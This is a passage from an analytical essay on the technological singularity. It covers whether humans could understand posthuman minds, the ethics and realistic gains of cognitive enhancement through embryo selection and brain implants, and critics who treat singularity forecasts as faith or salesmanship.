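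Even there, a history could remain continuous across a break in kind. If each generation altered itself slightly and still recognised its parents as much like itself, the descendants might be utterly unlike humans after a thousand generations, but a historian could still follow the line. Biologists already do this when they trace humans back to fish. The central subject of the history could be a line of descent, which Roden's concept of wide descent would extend to machines.

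Simon knows that people can tell such stories. He accepts that "big history", which starts with the Big Bang, is a legitimate approach, but he objects that it makes something new look like a continuation of something familiar. This warning is reasonable, but it is weaker than his claim that no coherent narrative could include both humanity and posthumanity.

### Unprecedented change

Simon (2018), in *History Begins in the Future*, calls a change "unprecedented" when it brings into existence a subject that has no earlier condition from which it could develop. If machines became conscious, they would be such a subject, because they would not have existed before in a less developed form. By contrast, when women gained the vote, an existing group acquired a new right, and a historian can describe the stages. Simon (2019), in *The Transformation of Historical Time*, distinguishes gradual, "processual"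 change from sudden, "evental" change, and his favourite example of evental change is the technological singularity.

Simon says he means this as a description of how people perceive a change, not of the change itself. As a claim about causes, it would be false, because any such machine would have a long history of research, factories and training data behind it. In *History in Times of Unprecedented Change*, he adds that his argument doesn't depend on whether the singularity, or any of the other events people expect, happens. He may well be right that many people now imagine the future as a sudden break, but their expectation is not evidence that the break will come, or that their concepts will fail if it does.

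Simon also has a practical reason for resisting comparisons with the past. Some historians now trace human changes to the planet back to the steam engine, early farming or even prehistoric hunters. Simon argues that this makes an urgent problem seem old and ordinary. It can, but knowing about the past can also help people decide what to do. For example, knowing that warming began with the burning of coal gives them a reason to burn less of it.

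Simon's own solution is to treat history as a series of unprecedented changes in which new subjects keep replacing old ones. People can then understand a coming break as one of a type that has occurred before. Robin Hanson did something similar with numbers when he used two past jumps in economic growth to estimate the size of a third. But if earlier breaks help people understand the next one, it is no longer entirely unprecedented. Simon accepts this tension because he thinks nobody can make sense of something that has no connection with what they know.

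Simon makes a stronger claim about the present in *Futuros em fuga, tecnologia e o colapso do entendimento* (Simon and Narita, 2020), an interview with the social scientist Felipe Ziotti Narita. The title refers to a "collapse of understanding", and Simon says that the world "overruns our concepts and our means and modes of understanding". He blames the way universities divide up knowledge. Technology, the climate, politics and the economy now change in different ways and affect one another, while each discipline studies only its own part. People struggle to understand even the separate changes, so they have little hope of following the interactions.

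This description of overload is plausible, but Simon offers no measure of it, and specialists who can't combine their results may still have the right concepts. His example of Earth system science, which brings several natural sciences together to study the planet as a whole, suggests that researchers can respond by reorganising their work, though he doubts that such new fields have gone far enough.

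Simon (2024), in *Disconnective futures*, argues that narrative is losing its ability to make sense of runaway technology. Even if that is true, people understand many things without a narrative about a lasting subject. For example, a chemist can explain why hydrogen and oxygen form water without describing a subject that lasts through the reaction.

### Could anything be permanently beyond human understanding?

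The claim that human concepts will fail has at least four versions. Imagining a human trying to read a book by a posthuman makes them easier to tell apart.

| Version of the claim | What would happen to the reader |
|---|---|
| Total failure | No sentence would ever translate into a human language |
| Permanent gaps | Much of the book would translate, but no unaltered human could ever follow certain chapters |
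| Missing concepts | People could follow the book after developing concepts that they do not yet have |
| Too little time | People could follow every chapter, but not soon enough for it to be useful |

In "On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme", Davidson argued that the idea of a completely different conceptual scheme, or way of organising the world in thought, makes little sense. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Conceptual schemes* explains that he connected a scheme with a set of languages that speakers can translate into one another. A completely different scheme would therefore need a language that nobody could translate into ours. Davidson argued that to recognise noises as speech, an interpreter has to work out what the speakers mean and believe, and can do so only by assuming they are right about many ordinary things. An interpreter who could find no such agreement would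 have no good reason to think the noises were speech.

This is a strong argument against total failure for any being that has beliefs and a language. Roden's imagined descendants have neither, so the argument doesn't rule them out. Davidson's view that belief requires language even supports the idea that they would have no beliefs. Roden also objects that nobody can say what is interpretable in principle without saying who is interpreting, because behaviour that baffles every human might be obvious to another posthuman.

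Davidson's argument doesn't rule out permanent gaps either. The philosopher Thomas Nagel pointed out in *The View from Nowhere* (1986) that people with a permanent mental age of nine could never understand general relativity, although they can talk with other adults about many things. If everyone were like them, nobody could state or understand the theory, but it would still be true.

In 1989 the philosopher Colin McGinn named this kind of limit "cognitive closure". A mind is closed to a theory if its ways of forming concepts can never lead it to understand that theory. Dogs are presumably closed to the theory of electrons. McGinn argued that there is a correct and unmysterious explanation of how brains produce consciousness, but that human minds can't form the concepts it needs. If he is right, humans may be closed to other theories too, and posthumans might use them routinely.

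McGinn's position makes permanent gaps in human understanding believable, but doesn't show that any exist. The long failure to explain consciousness might mean that humans can't solve the problem, or just that it is hard, and a hard problem can look unsolvable until someone solves it. People also sometimes understand a theory that they can't picture. Physicists calculate very accurately with quantum mechanics, even though nobody can visualise what it describes. People might still be able to write down and use a posthuman idea that they couldn't imagine.

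In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), the physicist David Deutsch argues that humans are "universal explainers", who can understand anything that can be explained, given enough time and memory. He relies partly on the fact that any general-purpose computer can run every program that another can, if it has enough time and storage. Deutsch thinks human minds are universal in a similar way, so a greater mind could be faster or have more memory but could not understand anything that people never could. He rejects the comparison with dogs because dogs don't create explanations at all.

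If Deutsch is right, total failure and permanent gaps are both impossible, and people can invent the concepts they lack. But the comparison with computers doesn't establish this by itself. A person can check every line of a long proof, as a computer might, and still not see why the theorem is true. Deutsch's argument also requires that people can always turn such a procedure into an explanation they can grasp. The history of science offers some support for this, since people have come to understand many things that once seemed hopeless, but it can't show that they will always succeed.

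Roden also denies that posthumans would be impossible in principle for humans to interpret. Because he rejects human essences, he argues that no fixed set of things is beyond human understanding. This argument is weaker than Deutsch's, since a limit on human understanding could be an ordinary fact about brains. People can't hear most bat calls, for example, and explaining why doesn't require a theory of human essence. Roden accepts that posthuman thought might in practice be incomprehensible to anyone without similar alterations.

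None of these replies addresses a shortage of time, and Deutsch explicitly assumes that people have enough. Deep Blue already searched far too fast for anyone to follow, although its programmers understood the method completely. A thousand people could divide up the full explanation of a posthuman decision, but each would know only a thousandth of it, and somebody would still have to combine the parts.

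## Whether humans should be enhanced, and whether it would help them keep up

If human minds are too slow or limited to follow greater ones, people could try to improve human minds. Human enhancement is the use of technology to raise human capacities above their normal range. A drug that restored a dementia patient's memory would be a treatment, while one that gave a healthy student a better memory than anyone has had would be an enhancement. Philosophers have argued for decades about whether enhancement is right, mostly without mentioning the singularity. But Vernor Vinge and Ray Kurzweil both saw enhancement as a way for people to remain part of what happens.

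### Amplifying minds and merging with machines

In his 1993 essay, Vinge described "intelligence amplification" as an easier route to superhuman intelligence than pure AI, because engineers could build on minds that already work without first having to discover what a mind is. Much of this work would be ordinary, such as improving computer interfaces and networks. He also suggested chess tournaments for teams of one person and one computer. Vinge preferred this route partly because people would be part of whatever became superhuman. But he worried that because humans evolved through deadly competition, an amplified person might be less kind than a machine built from scratch.

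Chess players later tried Vinge's suggestion of teaming up with computers. Garry Kasparov played a well-known match this way in 1998, and for some years a good human-computer team could beat a computer playing alone. Chess programs are now so strong that a human partner adds little or nothing. Such partnerships help people keep up only while they still have something to contribute. That may last longer in work where, unlike in chess, people disagree about the goal.

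Kurzweil expects people to merge with machines. In his 2005 book, he predicted that robots the size of blood cells would reach the brain through its capillaries and exchange signals with neurons, so people could extend their thinking without surgery. The machine part of a person's intelligence would then keep growing while the biological part stayed the same. On this view, people would keep up with machines because the machines would be part of them.

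It is doubtful that the biological part of an enhanced person would keep up with anything. Someone who plays the move a chess program recommends has a good move but may not understand it, and putting the program inside the player's head wouldn't change that. Kurzweil replies that the person is the whole system. If surgeons replaced a brain piece by piece and the patient noticed no change after any step, there would be no point at which the original person had gone. That is a reasonable argument that someone could survive the change, but it doesn't show that the survivor would still care about anything the original person cared about, and much of the moral dispute depends on whether they would.

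### Arguments in favour

*In Defense of Posthuman Dignity* (Bostrom, 2005) defends the transhumanist position that enhancements should be widely available, that adults should decide for themselves which to use, and that parents should normally decide for their future children. Bostrom's opponents, whom he calls bioconservatives, favour broad bans because they fear that enhancement would damage human dignity.

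Bostrom replies that a great increase in human powers need not be degrading, because people have already changed enormously without losing their dignity. A hunter-gatherer might regard someone who reads, flies and telephones other continents as posthuman. But those changes left newborn babies much as they were, so a hunter-gatherer's baby brought up in a modern city would grow into an ordinary modern adult. Changes to genes or brains would be harder to reverse.

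*The Reversal Test* (2006), by Bostrom and the philosopher Toby Ord, proposes a way to detect bias towards the status quo. Suppose someone believes that raising human intelligence would make things worse. The test is to ask them whether lowering it would also make things worse. If they say yes, they believe the present level is about the best possible, and they ought to explain why. If they can't, the most likely cause of their view is status quo bias.

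They added a second version for people who fear the change itself. In it, a poison in the water supply is about to lower everyone's intelligence slightly, and doctors prevent this with a permanent gene therapy that raises it by the same amount. Years later the poison disappears, and if people do nothing, they will become more intelligent than ever before. Hardly anyone would want to damage their brain to return to the old level, which suggests that people don't object to the higher level itself.

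The reversal test works well against a vague feeling that human nature is right as it is. It doesn't refute someone who can explain why a change in either direction would be worse. People might reasonably oppose making everyone a foot taller or a foot shorter, for example, because doors, beds and hearts suit people of the present size. The test also has little force against objections about fairness or relations between parents and children, since these concern how a change comes about and who receives it.

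The philosopher Julian Savulescu went further and argued in *Procreative Beneficence* (2001) that parents have a moral reason to select the child they expect to have the best life. He imagines a couple with two embryos that differ only in that one has a predisposition to asthma, and argues that they have no reason to choose that one. He applies the same reasoning to traits unrelated to disease, including intelligence. He doesn't want the law to enforce the duty, and he accepts that other moral reasons can outweigh it.

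The asthma example is easy because the embryos are otherwise identical. Real embryos would differ in hundreds of ways, and parents have no agreed scale for ranking a healthy, anxious child against a sickly, cheerful one. Savulescu can reply that parents don't need a complete ranking to know that some differences are improvements. Some advantages, such as being taller than one's rivals, also disappear when everyone has them. Intelligence is only partly like this, because one person's discovery can help everybody. Still, a duty to choose the best child would add to the existing pressure on parents. Fechtel (2026), in *Is Your Embryo Harvard Material?*, accuses embryo-screening companies of pushing parents to help their children compete from the first moments of life.

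### Equal rights and posthuman dignity

Francis Fukuyama, a political scientist, argued in *Our Posthuman Future* (2002) that equal rights depend on something all humans share once differences such as wealth, skin colour and talent are set aside. He called it "Factor X" and located it in the whole human combination of reason, emotion and moral choice, rather than in any single trait. If some families altered that combination in their children, the altered people might claim more rights than everyone else, who would have lost their best argument against that claim.

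Bostrom thinks this treats moral recognition as a fixed quantity, so giving it to new beings must take it from others. But Western societies have extended full moral status to women, non-white people and men without property, and nobody else lost it. The precedent only partly applies to enhanced people, because campaigners for those groups could argue that the excluded people had the same abilities as everyone else, while enhanced people's abilities would differ.

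A better reply is that moral status has a threshold, a view the philosopher Allen Buchanan defended in *Moral Status and Human Enhancement* (2009). On this view, anyone who can reason about right and wrong and answer for their actions has full rights, and greater intelligence doesn't add to them, so a professor has no greater right to life than a bus driver. This gives unenhanced people a principled claim to equality, but a more powerful group might not respect it.

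Dignity can also mean excellence of character, and Bostrom sees no reason why posthumans should lack it. He developed this idea in a later essay, drawing on the philosopher Aurel Kolnai. The New Atlantis' *Commentary on Bostrom* objects that Kolnai himself warned against just the kind of posthuman world that Bostrom goes on to imagine. This objection weakens Bostrom's use of Kolnai more than it weakens his main claim, since it would be strange if no being with greater powers than a human could be brave or generous.

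Other critics fear violence. The bioethicist George Annas and two colleagues wanted to make inheritable genetic changes a crime against humanity, because posthumans might enslave ordinary people or ordinary people might attack first. Bostrom expects a continuous range of people with overlapping abilities rather than two hostile species. He points out that the tallest 90 percent of the population don't kill or enslave the shortest 10 percent, though they already could.

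But tall people are no better at planning a war than short people, and the law restrains both because neither group far outclasses the police. Bostrom accepts that a being capable of taking over the planet would be different, and that its creator would have to make sure it was humane. His reassurance therefore covers modest enhancements much better than those that would make people as capable as a superintelligence.

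### Designed children and given ones

The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas made a subtler objection in *The Future of Human Nature* (2003). A child can question the way she was brought up and eventually reject it, but she can't do this with genes her parents chose for her. By choosing them with a plan in mind, her parents shape part of her life in advance, and she can never do the same to them. Habermas feared that this would make it harder for her to see her life as her own, and would undermine the equality between free people.

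Bostrom replies that a child whose parents chose her genes would have as much choice in life as one whose genes were picked by chance, and more if her parents had given her better health or a wider range of talents. He also recalls that people in the 1970s wrongly predicted that children would suffer severe psychological damage if they learned that they came from a test tube.

The record of test-tube babies is good evidence that knowing about an unusual conception does little harm. It is weaker evidence about Habermas's case, because those parents had no plan for their children's traits. Having more options also doesn't fully answer a complaint about who made the decision. A girl whose parents paid for musical genes may have a dozen careers open to her and still feel that she is letting them down by playing football. But parents who pay for years of piano lessons can cause the same feeling,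 and few people would ban the lessons. The objection is weaker still when parents choose among embryos produced by chance, because nobody has designed the child.

The German philosopher Hans Jonas warned that genetic technology would put future people in bondage to the dead. Bostrom answers that later generations will have better technology, so they could undo any change they disliked. This is persuasive for abilities but much less so for desires, because someone whose ancestors had designed her to be contented might never want to undo the change.

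Michael Sandel, a political philosopher at Harvard, objected to the attitude behind enhancement. In *The Case Against Perfection* (2007), he argued that parents should accept children as gifts and be open to what they did not choose. He thought a drive to master everything would leave less room for humility and weaken solidarity. People who know that their talents are partly luck have a reason to share with the less lucky. If talents became a matter of choice, successful people could claim to deserve everything they had, and parents who declined to choose might be blamed for a child's difficulties.

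When the bioethicist Leon Kass also appealed to the gifts of nature, Bostrom replied that those gifts include cancer, malaria and dementia, which people rightly refuse. The same reply applies to Sandel. He accepts medicine because it restores normal functioning, but his argument then depends on what is normal, and under the reversal test he must explain why the normal level should be the best one. This reply doesn't refute his point about solidarity, because that point is a prediction about how people would behave. The prediction would apply fully only if choice had replaced most of the luck, and embryo selection is nowhere near doing that.

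Kass also predicted that technical mastery of human nature would end in a world like Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World*, full of drugged and shallow people. Bostrom observes that Huxley's rulers deliberately stunt their citizens' minds, which is the opposite of enhancing them. He is right that Kass's outcome isn't inevitable. But his remedy, leaving the choice to individuals, protects people more from a tyrant than from the pressure they put on each other, such as competition between parents.

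### How much enhancement is too much

In *Truly Human Enhancement* (2014), the New Zealand philosopher Nicholas Agar distinguishes moderate enhancement, which raises abilities to about the highest level humans have reached, from radical enhancement, which raises them far beyond it. Both may be technically possible, but he thinks people have good reason to want only moderate enhancement.

Agar argues that much of what people value depends on human limits. Spectators enjoy a marathon because they can imagine running it and know roughly how hard it is. They would not be moved by a car covering the same distance much faster. In Agar's view, a radically enhanced person would get better results at almost everything but would lose touch with the friendships, achievements and experiences that make life worth living by human standards. The enhanced person might even have so little in common with the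 original person that the original would not really have survived.

The best reply compares radical enhancement to growing up. A five-year-old who loves hide-and-seek could not understand most of what she will care about at forty, and by then she will have lost nearly all her present interests. Few adults regret this change. Agar's defenders can answer that growing up leads to a life that other people already share and can recommend, while nobody can yet recommend a radically enhanced life from experience. That is a good reason for caution, but it doesn't show that such a life would be worse. David Roden, by contrast, argues from the same ignorance that we have an interest in becoming posthuman.

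Agar's distinction between moderate and radical enhancement is a problem for anyone who wants enhancement in order to keep up with machines. Moderate enhancement would produce more people like the best scientists alive today, but a society of such people might still be far too slow to keep up with machines that think a thousand times faster. Closing that gap would require radical enhancement, and if Agar is right, the people it was meant to help would have little reason to want it.

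### Cleverer without being better

Ingmar Persson and Savulescu raised a different danger in *The Perils of Cognitive Enhancement* (2008) and the book *Unfit for the Future* (2012). They argue that human moral psychology developed when people lived in small groups and had simple tools. People care most about relatives, neighbours and the near future, and feel more responsible for harm they cause than for harm they fail to prevent. These instincts worked well enough when one person could kill only a few others. Advances in knowledge have since made it possible for small groups to kill millions, and greater intelligence would speed up such advances.

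The argument relies on the claim that it is easier to harm people than to help them. A driver can kill several strangers in a few seconds, but rarely gets the chance to save as many. As weapons become easier to make, even a tiny proportion of malicious people becomes dangerous. If one person in a million would use a weapon of mass destruction, there are about 8,000 such people worldwide, and one might be enough to cause a catastrophe. Persson and Savulescu conclude that people urgently need moral enhancement, through education and perhaps drugs or genetic changes that increase altruism and a sense of justice.

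This is in tension with Savulescu's advice to parents. Choosing a more intelligent child may be best for that child, but the world may become more dangerous if many parents do it. The two positions are consistent, since one concerns a single child and the other the total effect, but the danger is a reason to hesitate over the advice.

John Harris, another philosopher who favours enhancement, worried in his reply that a treatment that made wrongdoing impossible would take away the freedom that gives good behaviour its value. He also argued that intelligence is a large part of morality, because people often do harm through false beliefs and bad reasoning. Clever people also invent vaccines and detect plots, so faster growth in knowledge helps defenders as well as attackers. Persson and Savulescu need to show that attackers gain more, which is plausible for attacks with germs but far from obvious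 for every kind of attack.

Their remedy is also hard to put into practice, because the people who most need moral enhancement are the least likely to volunteer for it, and a government that forced it on them would already have to be trustworthy. Their diagnosis is more convincing, and it implies that people's knowledge can keep up with events while their judgement falls behind. Raising intelligence alone might widen that gap.

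### What embryo selection can achieve

Embryo selection is the method of cognitive enhancement closest to ordinary use. In vitro fertilisation (IVF) usually produces several embryos, and doctors have long tested them for serious single-gene diseases. Companies now also compare embryos by polygenic score, which adds up the small effects of many genetic variants on a trait such as height or intelligence. Parents can then ask the clinic to implant the embryo with the highest score.

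The possible gain depends on how much the embryos differ in predicted IQ. If these predictions follow a bell curve, the best of ten will on average be 1.54 standard deviations above the mean. *Embryo selection for cognitive enhancement* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2014) assumes a standard deviation of 7.5 points, which gives a gain of about 11.5 points.

That figure would be right if a score explained half of the variation in IQ. IQ has a standard deviation of 15, so its variance is 225, and half of that is 112.5. Only about half of the genetic variance lies between children of the same parents, which leaves a variance of 56.25, or a standard deviation of 7.5. For a score that explains a share R² of the variation, the gain from ten embryos is about 1.54 × 15 × √(R²/2).

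Real scores explained much less. *Screening Human Embryos for Polygenic Traits Has Limited Utility* (Karavani, Zuk and colleagues, 2019) simulated the embryos of 500 couples from the genomes of 919 young Greek men. The score it used explained 4.3% of the variation in IQ. Choosing the highest-scoring of ten embryos gained about 3 IQ points over the average, and choosing from five, a typical number for one IVF cycle, gained about 2.5.

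Scores have improved since then. Radar Digital's *Nucleus Genomics offers embryo selection by estimated IQ* describes a model that the American company Nucleus presented in September 2026. In tests on siblings, the model explained about 19% of the variation in cognitive ability. Nucleus estimates a difference of 14.3 points between the worst and best of ten embryos. Parents who choose the best embryo instead of an average one should expect half of that, about 7.2 points, which is very close to what the formula gives.

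| Score | Variation in IQ explained | Gain from best of 5 | Gain from best of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shulman and Bostrom's assumption, 2014 | 50% | 8.7 points | 11.5 points |
| Karavani and colleagues, 2019 | 4.3% | 2.5 points | 3 points |
| Nucleus, 2026 | 19% | 5.4 points | 7.2 points |

Testing on siblings matters because, among unrelated people, a score can pick up differences in upbringing as well as in genes. *Suddenly, Trait-Based Embryo Selection* points out that these companies sell comparisons between embryos from the same family. The new figure may still be too high. A sceptical analysis, *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection*, estimated that parents could gain at most 6 points from ten embryos. All of these numbers come from models, and nobody has yet followed children selected in this way to adulthood.

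Results for individual families also vary widely around the average gain. Karavani and colleagues considered a case in which average parents chose the best of ten embryos using a much better genetic score than the team's own. The child's expected IQ was 106, but 95% of such children would fall between 88 and 125, and about one in four would fall below 100. The team also checked height predictions in 28 large families whose children had grown up. According to Science News' *Why screening DNA for ‘designer babies’ probably won’t work*, the child predicted to be tallest was the tallest in only seven families and was shorter than the family average in five.

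Radar Digital reports that the American Society for Reproductive Medicine concluded in December 2025 that polygenic screening lacked enough evidence of efficacy and safety for clinical use. In September 2026, an American advertising watchdog found that Nucleus had not shown it could identify which embryo would have the highest IQ as an adult. Nucleus said it would appeal. Sales have continued, and *Optimized Offspring* (D'Agostino, 2026) notes that some families are already buying a possible genetic advantage that others can't afford. This lends some weight to Fukuyama's fears about equality, although the advantage is small so far.

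A small average gain could matter more for society than for one child. If every child gained 7.2 points, three or four times as many people would have an IQ above 145, and more people might become outstanding scientists. But this would require nearly everyone to use IVF, which accounts for only a few per cent of births in the United States.

It would also take a generation. A child conceived at the end of 2026 will turn 25 in 2052, seven years after Kurzweil's date for the singularity. If the computing power that a dollar buys keeps doubling every sixteen months, it will grow about 440,000-fold in 25 years. Computing power isn't intelligence, so this growth can't be compared directly with the gain from selection. But developers could replace their AI models dozens of times before the first selected children finished school.

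### Ways to speed it up

Each additional embryo adds less than the one before. The best of 1,000 would be about 3.24 standard deviations above the mean, about twice the gain from ten. Better polygenic scores help more, but the gain rises with the square root of the variation explained, so a score must explain four times as much variation to double the gain.

Making eggs and sperm from stem cells in the laboratory would be a more powerful method. Clinics could then produce many more embryos and, in principle, breed several generations in a dish before any child was born. If each of five rounds added 11.5 points, the total would approach 58, although later rounds would probably add less. Shulman and Bostrom expected the effects of embryo selection alone over fifty years to be "significant (but likely not drastic)". SynBioBeta's *Herasight Develops Genetic Tests for Embryos That Can Reduce Disease*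 quotes Jonathan Anomaly of the screening company Herasight, who regards laboratory-made eggs and sperm as a priority because so few embryos are available now.

Gene editing could in theory introduce variants that the parents don't have. Tangermann (2026) reported in June, in *Scientists Concerned Latest Gene Editing of Human Embryos Could "Open the Floodgates"*, that scientists had edited human embryos at the single-cell stage in research. But intelligence depends on thousands of variants with tiny effects, so changing a few would achieve very little. Anomaly thinks editing many at once may be "quite a few years away". A child enhanced by any method would also need years to grow up.

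### What brain implants can do now

Brain-computer interfaces do not require waiting for a new generation, because surgeons can implant them in adults. Neuralink, which Elon Musk founded in 2016, places flexible electrodes in the part of the brain that controls movement. Software translates the activity there into commands, so a paralysed person can move a cursor by intending to move.

Tesla North's *From Paralysis to Neuroscience* (2026) reported in January that 21 people were using Neuralink's brain implant. Silverman's *Elon Musk's Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain* reported that the number had passed 30 by November. The US Food and Drug Administration had just allowed Neuralink to begin its first pivotal trial, the kind that can support an application to sell a device. People with ALS, a disease that gradually paralyses the body, may be eligible. The implant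 is still experimental.

Engineers measure the performance of these devices in bits per second. Picking one target out of 1,024 conveys 10 bits, so a user who does this correctly once a second conveys 10 bits per second. Tesla North gives 8 to 10 bits per second as the usual range for an able-bodied person with a mouse. Several Neuralink participants have exceeded that range, and one named Nick passed 10 bits per second in his first week.

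Moving a cursor by thought is a wonderful result for someone who can't move, and on a strict definition it may already slightly exceed normal performance. But a healthy person would gain almost nothing from it, since moving a cursor a little faster wouldn't make them think faster. Neuralink's first recipient, Noland Arbaugh, gained the ability to move a cursor with his mind, which Vance compares in *The Merge* with Musk's hope that humans and machines will become one. According to Contrary Research, Neuralink plans to explore implants for enhancement later, once the technology has proved consistently safe.

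Transfer rates will probably rise. Paradromics, a competitor of Neuralink, reports more than 200 bits per second from its device, and calculates that this is 10 to 20 times the rate demonstrated in trials by Neuralink and the research group BrainGate. The company's benchmark measures how much information the device can collect, not how fast a patient can use a computer with it.

A faster connection might not help much. In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (2025), Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister, neuroscientists at the California Institute of Technology, compared human performance in typing, speaking, video games and other tasks. They estimated that people think and act at only about 10 bits per second, although their senses take in around a billion. If that is correct, the limit is the brain's own processing, and most of the capacity of a cable that carries 200 bits per second out of the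 brain would go unused. Kurzweil's merger would have to add new thinking capacity, which none of these trials attempts.

### Whether the easy gains have gone

Robin Hanson expects enhancement to progress slowly because the easiest gains come first, much as Thorstad argued about research. Societies have been raising human mental performance for centuries through writing, schooling, better food and computers, so the remaining gains are likely to be harder.

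Intelligence test scores give this some support. Average scores rose by about three points a decade in many countries during the twentieth century, a trend known as the Flynn effect. At that rate, the 7.2-point gain that Nucleus predicts would have taken 24 years without genetic technology. The rise has since stopped or reversed in several rich countries, including Norway and Denmark. Researchers disagree about the causes, but improvements in schooling and nutrition may have already produced most of the gains they could.

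Evolution is a similar reason for caution. If a simple change to the brain could make people much cleverer without any drawback, natural selection should already have produced it. In *The Wisdom of Nature* (2009), Bostrom and Anders Sandberg found that this argument often fails because conditions have changed. A larger or more active brain needs more calories, which was a serious problem when people often went hungry but is a trivial one today. Some easy gains may therefore remain where the limits that shaped our evolution no longer apply.

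A new method can also start a new series of gains, as transistors did when vacuum tubes had reached their limit. Superintelligent machines might find such a method much sooner than human researchers would. People would then keep up with the machines by accepting changes to their own brains that the machines had designed, and they might be unable to check the designs themselves. They could still insist on trials in volunteers, but those would take years.

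## Critics who reject the forecasts as a kind of reasoning

Theodore Modis answered Kurzweil's curve with a different curve, and David Thorstad argued about how quickly research gets harder, so both used the forecasters' own kind of reasoning. Other critics reject that reasoning altogether. Some think the forecasts rest on beliefs about history that no evidence could settle, or that they are religion or salesmanship in technical language. Others take AI very seriously but think the forecasters have focused on the wrong thing, because people and organisations determine how fast a technology changes the world.

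### Questions that evidence may not settle

Fisher and Severini, political scientists at Georgetown University, divide the debate over artificial general intelligence (AGI) between "transformationalists", who expect it to transform society, and "skeptics", who doubt this. AGI means AI that matches or surpasses people across a range of tasks. Each camp has a strong and a weak form. Strong transformationalists such as Kurzweil consider the change inevitable, while weak ones such as Nick Bostrom consider it likely if present trends continue and superintelligence proves feasible. Weak skeptics such as Modis also forecast the distant future but expect a different curve. Strong skeptics think such forecasts are worthless or a distraction. The economist Daron Acemoglu, for example, refused to estimate AI's effects more than ten years ahead.

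Fisher and Severini suspect that the weak transformationalists owe more to the strong ones than they admit. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom relied on surveys of experts instead of Kurzweil's curves. But about 68% of the respondents came from conferences that the pollsters had run, and people who attend a conference on AGI probably expect AGI. Their answers may simply restate Kurzweil's assumptions as probabilities.

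According to Fisher and Severini, the camps' underlying disagreement is about three questions that science may never answer: whether intelligence can exist outside biology and people could recognise it, how long a period forecasters should consider, and whether innovation will overcome the obstacles to it. They wrote in January 2025, and AI has advanced enough since then to check how far evidence can answer these questions.

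No test could settle one part of the first question. Philosophers such as John Searle hold that a machine could imitate understanding without having any, so any behaviour might be imitation. But the forecasts depend only on what machines can do. A machine that designs a better chip has the same effect on the chip industry whether or not it understands chips. Fisher and Severini also wondered whether machines could ever tell relevant from irrelevant information without endless rules. That doubt is much weaker now that an OpenAI model has written hundreds of papers on open mathematical problems, since finding the few relevant facts is a large part of such work.

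The second question is harder because no fact determines the right time frame, but we can still compare how well different methods have performed. Von Foerster's population equation used nearly two thousand years of data and failed within four decades, so a long run of data does not by itself justify confidence. Acemoglu's ten-year limit is safer, but a forecaster who follows it cannot warn of a change fifteen years away.

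Fisher and Severini describe the third question as a contest between innovations and bottlenecks. If bottlenecks multiply faster, technology stagnates, and if innovations do, it heads for a singularity. For AI software, researchers try to measure something close to this with r, the return on research effort. Tadepalli's range for r is consistent with both slowing and accelerating progress. Poor measurement doesn't make the question unanswerable, however. Fisher and Severini's argument is stronger for the very long run, where the ceiling of an S-curve is hard to predict.

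Fisher and Severini's most useful point is that if AGI ever becomes inevitable, it will largely be because enough powerful competitors believed that it was. Vinge argued in 1993 that the advantages of superintelligence would be so great that nobody would hold back from building it. Companies and governments that expect AGI to arrive anyway have a reason to build it first, so they spend the money that brings it closer.

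Belief can attract money for an attempt but can't make it succeed. Alchemists had rich patrons for centuries and never made gold. The effect also depends on exactly what people believe. Someone who thinks AGI is inevitable has little reason to try to stop it, while someone who thinks it is likely unless people intervene has a strong one. In June 2026, Anthropic asked the whole industry, itself included, to prepare to slow down together in case AI models start building the next generation (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *Anthropic warns AI may soon begin recursive self-improvement*).

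A forecast can also do harm when people think it has already come true. In *Artificial Intelligence as Monism*, Hassani (2026) worries less about the singularity than about institutions that act as if it had arrived and hand important decisions to systems that are still brittle. A hospital would make this mistake if it stopped checking an AI's diagnoses because a technology leader had announced the singularity.

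### The charge of religion

Kurzweil's own statements make it easy to compare his forecasts with religion. He has called the singularity our "destiny", and he expects intelligence to spread from Earth until it saturates the universe. When the makers of a documentary asked him whether God exists, he answered, "Not yet." Fisher and Severini list the political philosopher John Gray among the critics who accuse him of replacing scientific argument with religious argument.

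In *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology*, Lindsay (2025) compares AGI forecasts to eschatology, the part of theology concerned with the end of the world. Lindsay's stronger objection is that definitions of AGI are "all over the map", because a forecaster who never defines AGI can always claim that it has arrived or that it is still on its way.

The resemblance to prophecy doesn't show that a forecast is false. A description of nuclear war sounds much like the Book of Revelation, but nuclear missiles exist. The resemblance can still justify checking a forecast with extra care, especially if it offers a way to avoid death, because many people have wrongly predicted the end of the world and most people would like not to die. Kurzweil, who was born in 1948, would be 97 in 2045, the year he predicts for the singularity.

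In *Belief in the Singularity Is Fideistic* (2012), the philosopher and computer scientist Selmer Bringsjord and two colleagues argued that people believe in the singularity on faith, without needing evidence or argument. They compared the singularity, a momentous event that nobody has seen, with miracles, and argued that neither pure reasoning nor observation adequately supported belief in it. They did not conclude that it would never happen.

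This is a better objection than the resemblance because it concerns the support for the belief. But support can change. In 2012 there was little sign of machines taking over AI research. Scribner (2026), in *The AI doomsday fear hidden in self-improving AI*, writes that researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI now report that the training of new models is increasingly automatic. The word "fideistic" still fits anyone who calls the singularity certain, but not someone who puts the chance at 30% and can say what would lower it.

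The political scientist Henry Farrell and the statistician Cosma Shalizi object that the whole vision comes from science fiction. Compact's *Reification and the Consciousness of the Tech Bro* reports their complaint that debates about AI still follow Vernor Vinge's ideas from the 1990s, decades before today's language models. A prediction is more impressive if someone made it before the technology existed, but Vinge's can also lead people to see his imagined machines in today's AI and overlook the differences.

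### The charge of self-interest

The computer scientist Jaron Lanier argued in *Who Owns the Future?* (2013) that describing software as an independent intelligence hides the people whose work it depends on. Translation programs, for example, learn from millions of translations by people who are not paid for this use. His complaint about payment is fair, but a program that learned everything from unpaid translators could still translate better than they do.

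Computer scientist Timnit Gebru and philosopher Émile Torres argued in *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024) that the race for AGI grew out of a family of movements, including transhumanism, with roots in twentieth-century eugenics. This history is a good reason to ask whose idea of a better future the companies are pursuing, but it is little evidence about whether AGI is possible. Francis Galton, who coined the word "eugenics", also developed the statistical idea of correlation, which works regardless of his politics. Gebru and Torres also object, independently of the history, that nobody can properly test the safety of a system that is supposed to do everything.

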